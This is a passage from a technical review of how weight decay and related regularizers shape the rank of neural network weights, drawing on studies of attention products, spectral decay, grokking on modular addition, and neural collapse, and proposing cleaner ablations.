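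Second, they measure the query, key and value matrices of all heads as one stacked matrix with 2,304 rows and 768 columns. If every head lost half of its 64 query, 64 key and 64 value directions, 1,152 directions would remain, which is still more than the number of columns. The stacked matrix could therefore keep its full rank of 768 while the rank of every head's products fell by half. Their results show that decay lowers rank in many kinds of matrix, but they don't directly test the theory of attention products.

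In the transformer, but not the other networks, strong decay also aligned consecutive matrices, so the main output directions of one matched the main input directions of the next. This happened even across the nonlinear function inside the MLP layers. Theory predicts such alignment for matrices that are multiplied directly. One conjecture is that the two MLP matrices behave partly like a product, so the penalty on their squared weights would act on weak directions much as it does in attention.

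### Two different results for the usual decay

*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* repeats the attention measurements in newer and larger models. Its main series is eleven OLMo-2 models, each with about 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter with λ between 0 and 1. Stronger decay again lowered the pseudo-rank of both products, W_QK and W_VP, but at λ = 0.1 both were still close to the full rank of 128, the head size. At λ = 1.0, the pseudo-rank of W_QK was about half of full rank, while that of W_VP was still nearly full. In models built like Llama 2, W_VP hardly changed up to λ = 1.0. Above that, its rank collapsed and the models performed worse.

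The definition of rank can't explain the difference from the results on the Pile, because both studies use the same formula for pseudo-rank. Even if one divided by the head size and the other by the full width of the matrix, this would only multiply all the values in one study by a constant, which could not create or remove a dependence on λ.

The total amount of decay is a better candidate. By the end of training, AdamW has multiplied the initial weights by about e^(−λS), where S is the sum of the learning rates over all the steps. The settings of the two studies imply these values:

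| Model | λ | Steps | Peak learning rate | Initial weights remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M model on the Pile | 0.1 | about 103,000 | 0.001 | 0.4% |
| OLMo-2, 20 tokens per parameter | 0.1 | about 14,300 | 0.0004 | 73% |
| OLMo-2, 20 tokens per parameter | 1.0 | about 14,300 | 0.0004 | 4% |
| OLMo-2, 140 tokens per parameter | 0.1 | about 100,000 | 0.0004 | about 3% |

The OLMo-2 models in the main series had a lower learning rate than the model trained on the Pile and about a seventh as many steps. The same λ therefore gave them about an eighteenth as much total decay, and most of the full-rank random initial matrix remained. Matching the Pile model's total decay would require a λ of about 1.8. On this account, the near-full rank at λ = 0.1 is largely due to short training.

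Longer training should then lower the rank, but the evidence is mixed. The OLMo-2 models trained on 140 tokens per parameter generally had a lower rank at λ = 0.1. (The last row of the table assumes that the final drop in their learning rate took 10% to 20% of the run.) However, the fully trained, publicly released OLMo-2 model of the same size saw about 144 times as much text as the main series, and its attention products also have nearly full rank. With the same batch size and learning rate, essentially nothing would remain of its initial weights. Total decay therefore can't explain the released model's rank, though it may explain the ranks in the main series.

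*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* conjectures that the learning rate schedule matters. The models trained on 140 tokens per parameter kept a constant learning rate for much of training before lowering it, while the shorter runs and the released model lowered it gradually along a cosine curve. The conjecture remains untested because the paper doesn't compare the same model trained for the same time under both schedules.

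### Position encoding and normalization

The architectures also encode position differently. The model trained on the Pile adds position information to the token vectors at the input, so the nuclear norm theorem applies to its W_QK. OLMo-2 rotates the queries and keys by angles that depend on position, which the theorem doesn't cover.

The rotation leaves some pressure toward sparsity. It splits the 128 coordinates of a query into 64 pairs and rotates each pair separately. Doubling a pair's rows in W_Q and halving its rows in W_K leaves every attention score unchanged, as with the incoming and outgoing weights of a ReLU neuron. The smallest L2 penalty this rescaling can reach is therefore proportional to the product of the norms of the pair's rows in the two matrices. Such a penalty can drive all of a pair's weights to zero if the pair contributes too little to the fit, which lowers the rank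 of W_QK by up to two.

OLMo-2 also normalizes the queries and keys before comparing them. The attention scores then don't depend on the overall size of W_Q or W_K, so both matrices can shrink without worsening the fit. There is no longer a fixed penalty to weigh against a direction's usefulness, as with batch normalization in the convolutional networks of Mehta and colleagues.

Both features could weaken the effect of decay on W_QK, but neither comes between W_V and P. If they were the main reason for the high ranks, W_VP should have lost rank as the theorem implies while W_QK stayed high, but the opposite happened. The features may still affect W_QK, though this is conjecture, and they do not explain the near-full rank of W_VP.

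Differences in batch size are another conjectured explanation, and one that fits W_VP better. As described earlier, fluctuating gradients make AdamW act roughly like an L2 penalty of strength λr, where r is the typical size of the gradient. Each OLMo-2 batch contained about 2.1 million tokens, compared with about 97,000 for the model trained on the Pile. If most of r comes from random variation between batches, and the two models have similar variation per token, then r is nearly five times smaller for OLMo-2. The nuclear norm penalty would then be weaker by the same factor for both products, at every λ and however long training lasted. One could test this by retraining one model with several batch sizes while keeping λ, the learning rate and the number of steps fixed.

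The models also differ in width, training text and total data, and a model that learns more may need more directions. Until someone varies these factors one at a time, we can infer little from λ = 0.1 alone about how much decay has lowered a model's rank.

### Penalizing the nuclear norm directly

Andriianov and colleagues add a nuclear norm penalty directly, which avoids the question of whether AdamW already applies one. Their method, spectral weight decay, replaces the usual shrinking step. After each Adam update, it subtracts γλUVᵀ from the new weight matrix, where γ is the learning rate and UΣVᵀ is the matrix's singular value decomposition. This lowers every singular value by γλ. If γλ is 0.001, a singular value of 1 shrinks by 0.1% in a step and one of 0.01 shrinks by 10%, whereas ordinary decay would shrink both by 0.1%. In practice, they approximate UVᵀ with the same kind of polynomial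 that Muon uses.

The experiment used LLaMA-type models trained on filtered web text. In a model with 257 million parameters, spectral decay of λ = 0.7 reduced the average effective rank by a factor of 2.17 and raised the validation loss by 1.10%, compared with training without decay. Spectral decay penalizes the nuclear norm of single matrices rather than of products inside attention heads, so this experiment doesn't test the attention theorem.

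Comparisons at similar loss show the same result. Andriianov and colleagues compressed models by replacing each matrix with the product of two thin matrices, and measured how much smaller a model could get before its loss rose 4% above that of the best uncompressed model. A model with 500 million parameters could be compressed 1.89-fold when trained with spectral decay, but only 1.14-fold with ordinary decay.

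The optimizer also affects the rank. With the same ordinary decay of 0.1, Muon and SOAP, which both use matrix structure, produced higher effective ranks than the other optimizers tested. This is expected for Muon, because its norm favours equal singular values. Adding spectral decay to Muon lowered the rank but raised the loss steeply. The increase in loss from lowering the rank therefore does not depend on the task alone.

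### What a lower rank at nearly equal loss shows

If two models trained on the same data reach nearly the same loss, but one has less than half the effective rank of the other, the task does not require the higher rank at that level of loss. The directions in the higher-rank model's weights therefore may not all reflect something in the data.

The higher-rank model may still rely on its extra directions. Andriianov and colleagues took a 124-million-parameter model trained with ordinary decay and applied spectral decay only during a short period of further training. Lowering the rank this way raised the loss much more than applying the penalty from the start. In one test, 1,000 further steps reduced the effective rank by only 15.9% but raised the loss by 2.46%. A network can depend on directions that the task doesn't require, because the rest of the network has learned to use them. The comparison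 probably overstates this dependence, since the further training in their main sweep used only about 1.3% as much text as the original training. With longer training, the model might have adapted to the lower rank with a smaller increase in loss.

The effective rank doesn't determine the loss either. Andriianov and colleagues also tried replacing the polynomial approximation with an exact computation of the singular values, then setting the smallest ones to zero. The effective rank changed in almost the same way during training, but the final loss was higher.

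Whether a 1.10% rise in loss is small depends on the purpose. The 124-million-parameter model had a loss of about 3.1. If the larger model's loss was near 3, the rise is about 0.03 per token, or about 3% in perplexity, which is several times the whole spread in the Pile experiment at an MLP decay of 0.1. The average can also hide a much larger rise on a few tokens. If the entire rise fell on 1% of the tokens, their loss would rise by 3, making the correct token about twenty times less probable. A low-rank model could therefore get much worse at predicting rare names or facts while its average loss hardly changed.

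### Equal loss and different functions

Models with equal loss can still give different outputs, as can models with equal accuracy, and there is evidence of this in the OLMo-2 experiments. In the main series, the gap between validation loss and training loss shrank as λ rose. If two of these models have the same validation loss but different training losses, they must give different predictions on the training text. Stronger decay also changed the models' internal vectors, so that linear classifiers could predict the sentiment of a film review or the topic of a news article from them more accurately.

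With 140 training tokens per parameter, the OLMo-2 model with λ = 0.1 had a lower validation loss than the model with λ = 0.3 (2.609 compared with 2.621), but the λ = 0.3 model performed noticeably better after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* suggests that lower attention rank may contribute to this, but describes the evidence as correlational because it is hard to change the rank while keeping the internal vectors the same.

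The regularizer can change the learned function much more when the data are noisy. Andriianov and colleagues trained a multilayer perceptron on 3,000 MNIST digits after replacing 60% of the labels at random. Its accuracy on correctly labelled test images was 45.7% without decay, 45.8% with ordinary decay and 63.6% with spectral decay. The training labels were the same in all three cases, so the spectral penalty affected which function the network learned. The researchers attribute the gain to lower rank, which limits how many wrong labels the network can memorize. This is plausible, but spectral decay also reduces the overall size of the weights, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

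Of the four situations described earlier, a change in rank at equal loss rules out only the first, in which every solution shares the structure. Comparing outputs on the same inputs would help distinguish the other three.

### What else changes with λ

Changing λ also changes how fast a network learns. At the balance between decay and updates that Chou calculated, each step changes the weights by about √(2γλ) of their size, where γ is the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.0004, raising λ from 0.1 to 1.0 increases this fraction from 0.9% to 2.8%. If normalization follows a layer, the overall size of that layer's weights doesn't affect the output, and the larger relative step may be the main effect of the decay. An experiment meant to vary the penalty would then mostly vary the effective learning rate.

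Andriianov and colleagues and *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* both cite earlier work on this effect, but neither separates it from the penalty when measuring rank. A useful control would change λ and γ in opposite directions, for example from λ = 0.1 with γ = 0.001 to λ = 1.0 with γ = 0.0001. Both runs have the same γλ, so decay erases old weights at the same rate, and the relative steps are the same size at balance. The weights end up about ten times smaller in the second run. If the rank differs between the runs, the penalty on size is the more likely cause; otherwise, the speed of learning and forgetting is the better explanation. The OLMo-2 study trained nine models with three learning rates and three values of λ to test fine-tuning. Measuring the attention ranks of those models would be a good first step because it would take little compute.

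The effect of weight decay also depends on which layers it is applied to. In the Pile experiment, decay in the MLP layers had a much larger effect on perplexity than decay in attention. In the OLMo-2 series, λ changed throughout the network except in the token embeddings, and validation loss was lowest at λ = 0.6. This improvement may have come from the MLP layers, with the lower attention rank as a side effect, so it does not show that lower attention rank improves a language model.

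Implicit bias and the full-size initial matrix both affect the rank at λ = 0, so that run is not a neutral baseline. With AdamW, a researcher can separate the initial matrix from what the network has learned at any λ. The final weights are the initial weights multiplied by a known factor, approximately e^(−λS), plus a sum of decayed updates. Subtracting the shrunken initial matrix, rather than the original one, therefore leaves the learned part. For an attention product, a researcher has to do this subtraction for each weight matrix before multiplying them. If the learned parts have similar ranks at every λ, decay lowered the total rank mainly by shrinking the initial weights.

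### A cleaner ablation

A cleaner experiment would start every run from the same initial weights, present the same batches in the same order, and vary the decay only in the matrices under study. The design of Kobayashi and colleagues comes closest. Runs with the same γλ would control for the speed of learning, and a second set at λ = 0 with larger initial weights would help show how much of the low rank comes from implicit bias. Since weak directions can shrink slowly, the runs should continue until both the loss and the rank have settled. If that takes too much compute, measuring both at several points would at least show whether the rank is still falling.

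The comparison should then use models with the same loss and check whether they also make the same predictions. For language models, this means comparing all the token probabilities on the same texts, including rare words and kinds of text that were scarce in training. Two models with the same λ but different random seeds also disagree somewhat, so their disagreement is the baseline for judging the effect of decay. None of these four studies reports such a comparison, so they show that decay can remove many directions with little increase in average loss, but not whether the resulting models still make the same predictions.

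## Regularizer ablations on small tasks with a known algorithm

Modular addition allows a more direct test of whether weight decay changes the computation. Researchers have worked out the algorithm that small networks learn for this task, and they can test for it without measuring rank. Weight decay often determines whether and when a network learns the algorithm, but some networks learn it without decay. The rank of the weights depends on how many frequencies the network uses, and the task does not fix that number.

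### Addition as rotation

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan et al., 2023) describes a one-layer transformer trained to compute a + b modulo 113. The model had token vectors of length 128, four attention heads and an MLP layer with 512 neurons. The training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. With AdamW, a learning rate of 0.001 and λ = 1, the network memorized these pairs within about 1,400 steps but took around 10,000 to answer new pairs correctly.

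The network adds numbers by rotating points around circles:

1. The embedding matrix converts each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), for a few frequencies w = 2πk/113. This gives a an angle on one circle per frequency.
2. The attention and MLP layers multiply these values to add the angles, using cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching identity for the sine.
3. For each possible answer c, the output matrices combine the results with cos(wc) and sin(wc), which gives cos(w(a + b − c)).
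4. The network adds these cosines over all its frequencies. Each one equals 1 at the correct answer, while at wrong answers they partly cancel.

The main network used the frequencies k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With k = 14 alone, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct answer, which scores 1. With k = 35 alone, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. If all five frequencies have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and this wrong answer scores about 1.4.

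Several tests support this description. Five cosine waves account for 95% of the variance in the network's scores, and 433 of the 512 neurons mostly follow a simple formula with a single frequency. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70%. Because these tests measure particular waves, they can identify the algorithm whatever the rank of the weights.

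Weight decay may have shaped part of the algorithm too. Two of the four heads only make the embedded waves larger and do none of the multiplication. Nanda and colleagues speculate that decay keeps the embeddings small, so the network uses these heads to compensate. If so, a researcher who described the two heads correctly could still wrongly conclude that addition requires them.

### Rank counts the frequencies

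The matrix that turns neuron activations into scores uses one cosine direction and one sine direction for each frequency, so five frequencies give ten directions. Nanda and colleagues found that these ten directions reproduce the matrix with an error below 0.55% of its Frobenius norm. The matrix therefore has a rank of about 10, out of a possible 113. Keeping only the parts of the activations along these directions halved the loss. Removing those parts raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing all 113 answers with equal probability.

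In this matrix, low rank describes the computation accurately, but the task doesn't require a rank of 10. Four other runs that differed only in random seed used three or four frequencies, which gives a rank of 6 or 8. One frequency would be enough in principle, because its cosine is largest only at the correct answer. But the nearest wrong answer would score just 0.0015 less, so the network would need very large weights to separate them.

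The maximum-margin network of Morwani and colleagues is at the opposite extreme and uses all 56 frequencies. A score matrix with a cosine and a sine direction for each frequency would have rank 112. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier studies found that one-layer MLPs use every frequency and one-layer transformers use far fewer. The rank can therefore be 6 in one network and 112 in another even though both add by rotation. Different training settings can also produce different circuits, so researchers still have to check the algorithm in each run.

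### Training with less weight decay

Nanda and colleagues found that their networks did not generalize without weight decay or some other form of regularization. Weaker decay made generalization take much longer. They attribute this to weight decay favouring the Fourier algorithm, which has a lower weight norm than the memorized solution.

Tracking the waves during training supports this explanation. From about step 1,400 to step 9,400, the network gradually built its waves while the test loss stayed high. It then lost what remained of the memorized solution, and the test loss fell sharply. At these settings, decay shrinks the initial weights to 25% of their size by step 1,400 and to less than 0.01% by step 9,400. The late simplification therefore mostly removed weights the network had learned during memorization, rather than what was left of the initial weights.

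Yunis and colleagues compared runs with different amounts of data and weight decay on nearly the same task. They used the same entropy measure of rank as in their larger networks.

| Pairs used for training | λ | New pairs | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | not learned | stays high |
| 30% | 1 | learned suddenly, after a delay | falls at the same time |
| 70% | 0 | learned gradually | falls |
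| 90% | 0 | learned | low from early in training |

The first two runs can't show whether decay lowered the rank directly or only by helping the network find the general rule, because both the rank and the learned function changed. The runs with more data show that decay isn't necessary for generalization or for a lower measured rank. However, the 70% run differs from the first two in other training settings as well as the amount of data.

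The singular values of the low-rank weights also differed with and without decay. In the 90% run without decay, many singular values stayed above 1, and the largest was greater than in the run with decay. With λ = 1 and 30% of the data, most singular values fell close to zero. The entropy measure gives a low rank in both cases because it can fall either when a few values grow or when the rest shrink, but a count of non-negligible singular values could be very different between the two. Yunis and colleagues caution that high-rank solutions might generalize too, and the networks that use all 56 frequencies are an example.

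A better ablation would train on 90% of the pairs at several values of the weight decay coefficient λ, since even the run at λ = 0 should then generalize. Comparing the number of frequencies and the rank of each matrix across these runs would show whether weight decay changes the set of frequencies the network uses or only removes weights outside that set.

Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, measured how much weight decay (λ) a small transformer needs to generalize on addition modulo 97 when trained on half the pairs. Almost no runs generalized below about λ = 0.016, and nearly all did by λ = 0.1. Raising λ from 0.1 to 2 shortened the time to generalization from 1,090 epochs to 83, but at λ = 10 the attention heads collapsed to identical patterns. The threshold applies to a fixed length of training, and Verma does not claim that generalization requires weight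 decay.

These runs also show that networks can generalize before decay has erased their initial weights. With Verma's batch size, an epoch is about nine or ten steps. At a learning rate of 0.001, decay had left about a third of each initial weight when the networks with λ = 0.1 generalized, and about a fifth when those with λ = 2 did. The weight matrices therefore still contained a sizeable full-rank random part.

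### Generalization without weight decay

*Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) gives the clearest evidence that the algorithm doesn't depend on weight decay. It derives exact wave-shaped weights for a network with one hidden layer, and reports that training with several optimizers approximately reaches these weights with or without regularization. Regularization made the network generalize after fewer epochs and with less training data. Learning the same algorithm doesn't show that the two kinds of training lead to the same rank. If both networks used every frequency, as the one-layer MLPs mentioned above did, the rank would be high with or without decay.

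Rounding errors can also make weight decay look more necessary than it is. Networks usually turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding e⁻¹⁷ to 1 gives exactly 1, so once the correct score exceeds the others by enough, the computed loss for that example is zero and the correct score receives no further gradient. Weight decay can delay this by keeping the scores small.

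*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) replaces softmax with a more stable function called StableMax. With this change, fully connected networks with two hidden layers generalized on three common grokking datasets without regularization, and without the rapid fall in weight norm that usually accompanies generalization. A run that fails to generalize without weight decay (λ = 0) may therefore have stopped learning for numerical reasons. These results cover accuracy and weight norm, so they don't show whether the networks learned the Fourier algorithm or had low-rank weights.

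*Why Do You Grok?* (2024) cites earlier work showing that networks can grok with plain Adam, though the effect is stronger with AdamW. Even without weight decay, Adam tends to keep the largest weight small.

Implicit bias also plays a role in theories of delayed generalization. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal by Kumar and colleagues that a network first fits the data with nearly fixed internal features and only later learns new ones. This change need not involve weight decay. Verma credits Lyu and colleagues with separating the implicit bias early in training from the bias later on, although Yunis and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that weight decay seems critical. Both ideas concern when a network generalizes, and neither is enough to determine which algorithm it learns for modular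 addition or the rank of that solution.

The Fourier algorithm can also arise outside neural networks. Truong and colleagues describe work by Mallinar and colleagues on a kernel method, which compares inputs using a similarity function and repeatedly adjusts the features it compares. This method also grokked modular arithmetic, and its learned features implemented the Fourier algorithm without gradient descent or a network's weight matrices. The structure of modular addition therefore seems to favour solutions built from waves under several kinds of training, even though a memorized table would also fit the training data.

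### Separation that continues after generalization

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) compared λ = 1 with λ = 0 on two other small tasks. In the Dyck task, a transformer trained on only 50 sequences of opening and closing brackets predicts how deeply nested each position is. In SCAN, a larger transformer translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Each setting had three runs.

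On the Dyck task, the three largest singular values of the query matrix started at about 1.39, 1.36 and 1.34. In one run with weight decay, the largest was 1.24 after 20,000 steps and the second was below 0.001, so the matrix was almost exactly rank one. In the runs without weight decay, the gap between the two largest values never exceeded 0.14. On SCAN, the gap grew to between 0.19 and 0.62 with weight decay but stayed below 0.04 without it.

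None of the six runs without weight decay generalized, so they differ from the others in both the regularizer and the function they learned. The timing of the gap between singular values is more informative. This gap was still small when the Dyck networks generalized, after 600 to 1,400 steps, and it kept growing for thousands more. Xu concludes that weight decay separated the singular values after the network had already learned the task.

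Another possible explanation is that the query matrix already contained a learned rank-one part when the networks generalized, but the random initial weights hid it. With the learning rate of 0.001 used for Dyck, between 25% and 55% of each initial weight remained at that point. On SCAN, where the learning rate was 0.0001, between 67% and 78% remained. As weight decay removed the random weights, the rank-one part would have become visible even if it had stopped changing.

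Subtracting the shrunken initial matrix from the weight matrix at the moment of generalization would distinguish these explanations. If the remainder is already close to rank one, later decay mainly removed the initial weights that hid the low rank. If the remainder has many sizeable directions that disappear afterwards, decay simplified what the network had learned. In both cases, the full matrix was less simple when the network first generalized than its final rank suggests.

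Dyck also has an obvious algorithm, which is to add one for each opening bracket and subtract one for each closing bracket. The singular values don't show whether these networks use it. To test that, one would have to look for a running count in the activations, as Nanda and colleagues looked for waves.

### Truncating the change instead of the weights

The truncation test in Xu's other preprint, described earlier for the smallest model, seems to contradict the link between simple algorithms and low rank. The full set of runs covers three model sizes and five decay strengths, and each model learns x + y, xy and x² + y² modulo 97 at once. The table shows the accuracy after Xu truncated each matrix's change to rank 64, except in the embeddings and output matrices.

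| Model | λ = 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 315,000 weights | 67% | 61% | 22% | 21% | 3.5% |
| 580,000 weights | 87% | 66% | 38% | 29% | 3.3% |
| 2.2 million weights | 74% | 75% | 70% | 19% | 8.2% |

All 15 networks were more than 97% accurate before truncation. But the preprint truncates only the change from initialization, not the final matrices, so erasing the initial weights could have caused the damage in all three models.

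A network with low-rank weights could fail this test. If a final 128-by-128 matrix has rank 10, truncating it to rank 64 changes nothing. But its difference from a random initial matrix has rank at least 118, and dropping the weaker half of the difference's singular directions leaves an error of about 30% of the initial matrix's norm. If decay has reduced the final matrix to a third of the initial norm, that error is about as large as the final matrix.

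The measured spectra fit this explanation. In Xu's measurements, 77% to 80% of the directions account for 99% of the sum of squared singular values. The corresponding figure is 77% for a square random matrix and averages about 82% for random matrices with the mix of shapes in these networks. The shape of the spectrum also hardly changed with λ. Xu interprets this as the same distribution of singular values supporting a different computation, but we would also expect it if the same kind of random matrix dominated every difference.

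The erased initial weights can also explain the contrast in the preprint's title, *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*. Xu recovered 93% to 99% accuracy using only five directions of the training path, each a coordinated change to all the weights. AdamW's decay shrinks all the initial weights by the same factor, so the erased part is always a multiple of one fixed vector. This part takes up only one direction of the training path but has full rank within each matrix. Weight decay alone would therefore produce the contrast, even if the learned part of every matrix had low rank.

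A third method in the preprint treats each matrix's change as one long vector and looks for a few patterns shared by all the matrices. Keeping half the patterns gave at most 11% accuracy. This is weak evidence about the algorithm because long random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so independent random initial matrices would need almost as many patterns as there are matrices.

It is less clear why accuracy stayed above 99% when Xu truncated only the output matrices to rank 64, even though decay had also erased their initial weights. Perhaps their final weights were larger relative to the initial ones, or errors in the last layer do less damage because no later layers amplify them. The inner matrices may also need more directions. Yunis and colleagues found low entropy in all the final matrices of their network, but it learned only addition, and a network that learns three tasks may need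 a higher rank.

Truncating the final matrices of the same 15 networks would settle much of this without new training. Runs at λ = 0 would also help if they generalized, because no initial weights would be erased. Both of Xu's studies are single-author preprints, so the results also need independent replication.

### Penalizing rank during training

Penalizing rank directly gives stronger evidence than observing that rank falls as a network generalizes. *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (Li, 2026) replaced ordinary weight decay with a nuclear norm step similar to Andriianov and colleagues' spectral decay. The network normalized its queries and keys, as OLMo-2 does, and learned addition modulo 97 from 40% of the pairs.

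With the new penalty, test accuracy passed 95% within 3,000 steps, while with ordinary decay it was still below 50%. In the first 500 steps, the stable rank of the query and key matrices fell from about 35 to 3 with the new penalty and to about 25 with ordinary decay. The starting value is close to the 32 expected for a random 128-by-128 matrix, so ordinary decay had barely changed the rank.

Li's comparison is limited because it tested only weak decay. As a useful control, Li matched the new step's overall length to that of ordinary decay at each λ. But the largest λ in the sweep was 0.05, whereas Nanda and colleagues had used 1. At the usual learning rate of 0.001, ordinary decay with λ = 0.05 would shrink the initial weights by only 14% in 3,000 steps, so slow generalization is unsurprising.

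By the same calculation, 500 steps of the new penalty at that learning rate would lower each singular value by only about 2.5% of the typical singular value, which is too little to bring the stable rank down to 3 on its own. Either the learning rate, which the draft doesn't give, was much higher, or the gradient of the loss caused most of the fall in rank.

Li calls the work a preliminary draft and acknowledges it doesn't establish a causal link between lower rank and generalization. The work also needs more random seeds and tasks. The attention matrices had a visible block pattern, which Li considers consistent with an algorithm, but the draft includes no test for Fourier waves. Faster generalization could therefore come from a different algorithm or from another effect of the penalty.

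An earlier method penalized the entropy of the weights' singular values. This entropy determines effective rank. According to Truong and colleagues, DeMoss and colleagues (2024) found that this penalty induces grokking and that their approach can compress networks 30 to 40 times. Together with Li's result, this suggests that pressure toward low rank can help a network leave a memorized solution, but it doesn't show that generalization requires low rank.

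Truong and colleagues studied the entropy of internal activations instead of weights. In all ten runs on modular arithmetic, this entropy fell below a threshold before the network generalized, on average 1,020 steps earlier. To test whether the fall affected generalization, they mixed the network's internal representations during training to keep the entropy high. This delayed generalization by about 5,000 steps. In a larger experiment that also kept the weight norm on its usual path, the delay was about 8,300 steps, and 28 of 30 networks eventually generalized.

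The control makes it unlikely that a change in weight norm caused the delay, but mixing the representations could also interfere directly with the algorithm. In five runs, the entropy fell as the representations became more aligned with Fourier waves, with an average correlation of −0.82. If the entropy falls because the waves form, then preventing the fall also obstructs the waves, and we can't tell from the delay which of the two matters. Truong and colleagues do not claim to have fully established causation, and they found that the entropy also collapsed in MLPs that never generalized.

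## Changing the task while keeping the regularizer fixed, and removing the structure

Stronger weight decay can lower the rank of a network's weights on the same data, so the data alone do not determine the rank. To test whether the data also influence it, researchers keep the regularizer fixed and change what the network has to learn. Networks trained on real image classes end with lower rank than networks trained on random ones, and in some settings the number of classes or outputs predicts the rank. The prediction usually works only when weight decay is strong enough to remove the directions that the task doesn't use. In a further experiment, researchers delete directions from a trained network to find out which ones it doesn't need.

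### True and random labels

Yunis and colleagues trained a four-layer perceptron on CIFAR-10 twice, once with the true labels and once with completely random labels. They adapted the experiment from Zhang and colleagues, who had shown that even small networks can memorize random labels. Both runs used SGD with momentum for 300 epochs. They kept the learning rate at 0.001 because networks trained with the original experiment's decaying schedule fitted random labels only late in training.

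The networks trained on true and random labels both reached zero training error, but the middle layers had a much higher effective rank with random labels. With true labels, consecutive matrices in the middle layers aligned and stayed aligned, even without weight decay, whereas with random labels the alignment appeared and then faded.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* extends the comparison to a VGG image classifier and an LSTM, with similar results but weaker alignment. The LSTM never fitted the random labels perfectly, so its two runs differ both in their labels and in how well they fit the data.

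Since the images were the same, features of the inputs such as unused pixels cannot explain the difference in rank. More likely, images in a real class share features, so a few directions are enough to classify thousands of examples. Shared features don't help predict random labels, so the network has to memorize them, which takes about 166,000 bits for 50,000 images with ten equally likely labels.

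Random labels don't require high rank. If every image has a different value along some direction, a first layer of rank 1 could pass that value on, and the later layers could use it to look up the label. The experiment shows that the task influences the rank gradient descent reaches, but not that the task requires that rank. Random labels probably also keep the gradients large for longer, so the weights may simply move further in 300 epochs. Training networks with different fractions of random labels and comparing them at equal training loss would help separate these explanations.

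### Neural collapse

In classifiers, the number of classes can give a more exact prediction. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described neural collapse, a pattern that appears when training continues after the network has fitted its training set. The last layer's input vectors for all the images in a class converge to the class mean. The class means, measured from their average, have equal lengths and equal angles between them, and the rows of the last weight matrix line up with them.

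*Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (Rangamani and Unal, 2026) notes that the collapsed features of a classifier with C classes lie in a subspace of C − 1 dimensions. One dimension is missing because the class means add up to zero. With three classes, for example, the means point in three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. With ten classes, they span nine dimensions.

In the last layer, this explains little about why the weights have low rank, because a matrix with one row per class can't have rank above C anyway. Earlier layers are a better test, and researchers have measured collapse there too. If the collapse is complete, every non-zero row of a weight matrix is parallel to a class mean. A 512-by-512 matrix would then have rank at most 10 in a network with ten classes, and at most 100 in a network with 100.

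### Fewer directions than classes

Weight decay can push the rank below its value under neural collapse. In *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024) study a simplified network in which the outputs of the early layers are free variables. Training adjusts these together with the last L weight matrices, using squared error and an L2 penalty. They prove that full collapse is not the best solution if L = 3 with at least 10 classes, or if L is at least 4 with at least 6 classes. They construct a better solution whose rank grows only as the square root of the number of classes.

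For ten classes, the construction works as follows:

1. Assign each class a different pair of items from a set of five. There are exactly ten such pairs.
2. Represent each class by a vector of length 5, with ones for its two items and zeros elsewhere. These vectors span only five dimensions.
3. Add one neuron for each pair, with weight −1 on the two items in that pair and weight 1 on the other three. Its input is −2 for the class with the same pair, 0 for a class with one item in common and 2 for a class with none.
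4. Apply ReLU, which changes −2 to 0. The 10-by-10 table of values had rank 5 before this step and has rank 10 after it, so the last matrix can fit the target outputs, which are 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other nine.

(The actual solution also scales these numbers to minimize the penalty.) Rank-5 intermediate matrices are therefore enough for ten classes. The penalty favours them for the same reason it favours low rank in a product of many matrices.

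Gradient descent also found very low-rank solutions in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Both datasets have ten classes, but the rank varied with the training settings. Strong weight decay, a high learning rate and narrow layers all lowered the rank. With weak decay, a low learning rate or wide layers, the rank was higher and the network often reached full collapse. Because a solution with a lower penalized loss exists, Súkeník and colleagues conclude that the implicit bias of training causes full collapse when it occurs.

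The result also depends on the architecture. The same three researchers report the opposite for ResNets and transformers in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025). Both have skip connections, which Dai and colleagues showed can weaken the low-rank bias of an L2 penalty in linear networks. This may explain the difference.

### Regression with several outputs

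Rangamani and Unal looked for a similar pattern in networks that predict numbers instead of classes. In a network with t outputs, they call a layer collapsed when nearly all the variation in its features lies in t directions, these directions match the targets, and the weights act on the same directions. They found collapsed layers below the final layer in perceptrons and ResNets trained on robot control, simulated driving, age estimation and other tasks.

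The most informative tests had outputs that depended on each other. In one dataset, the four outputs are repeated measurements of the same GPU program's running time, so they are nearly one-dimensional. In a synthetic dataset, the ten outputs vary in only two dimensions. In both, the stable rank of the features in the collapsed layers matched that of the targets rather than the number of outputs. Stable rank is insensitive to weak directions, but a separate measurement also showed little variation outside the one or two main directions.

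These comparisons don't strictly keep the regularizer fixed, since λ ranged from 0.0001 to 0.005 across the real datasets. In a sweep on one dataset, the choice of λ affected the structure of the weights. Rangamani and Unal trained a ResNet-18 to predict speed and steering angle from images in a driving simulator, with λ set to 0, 0.00005, 0.0005 or 0.005. The networks with little or no decay also reached low training and test losses, but the later weight matrices aligned with the two main feature directions only at λ = 0.005. Their stable rank was also lower at higher λ.

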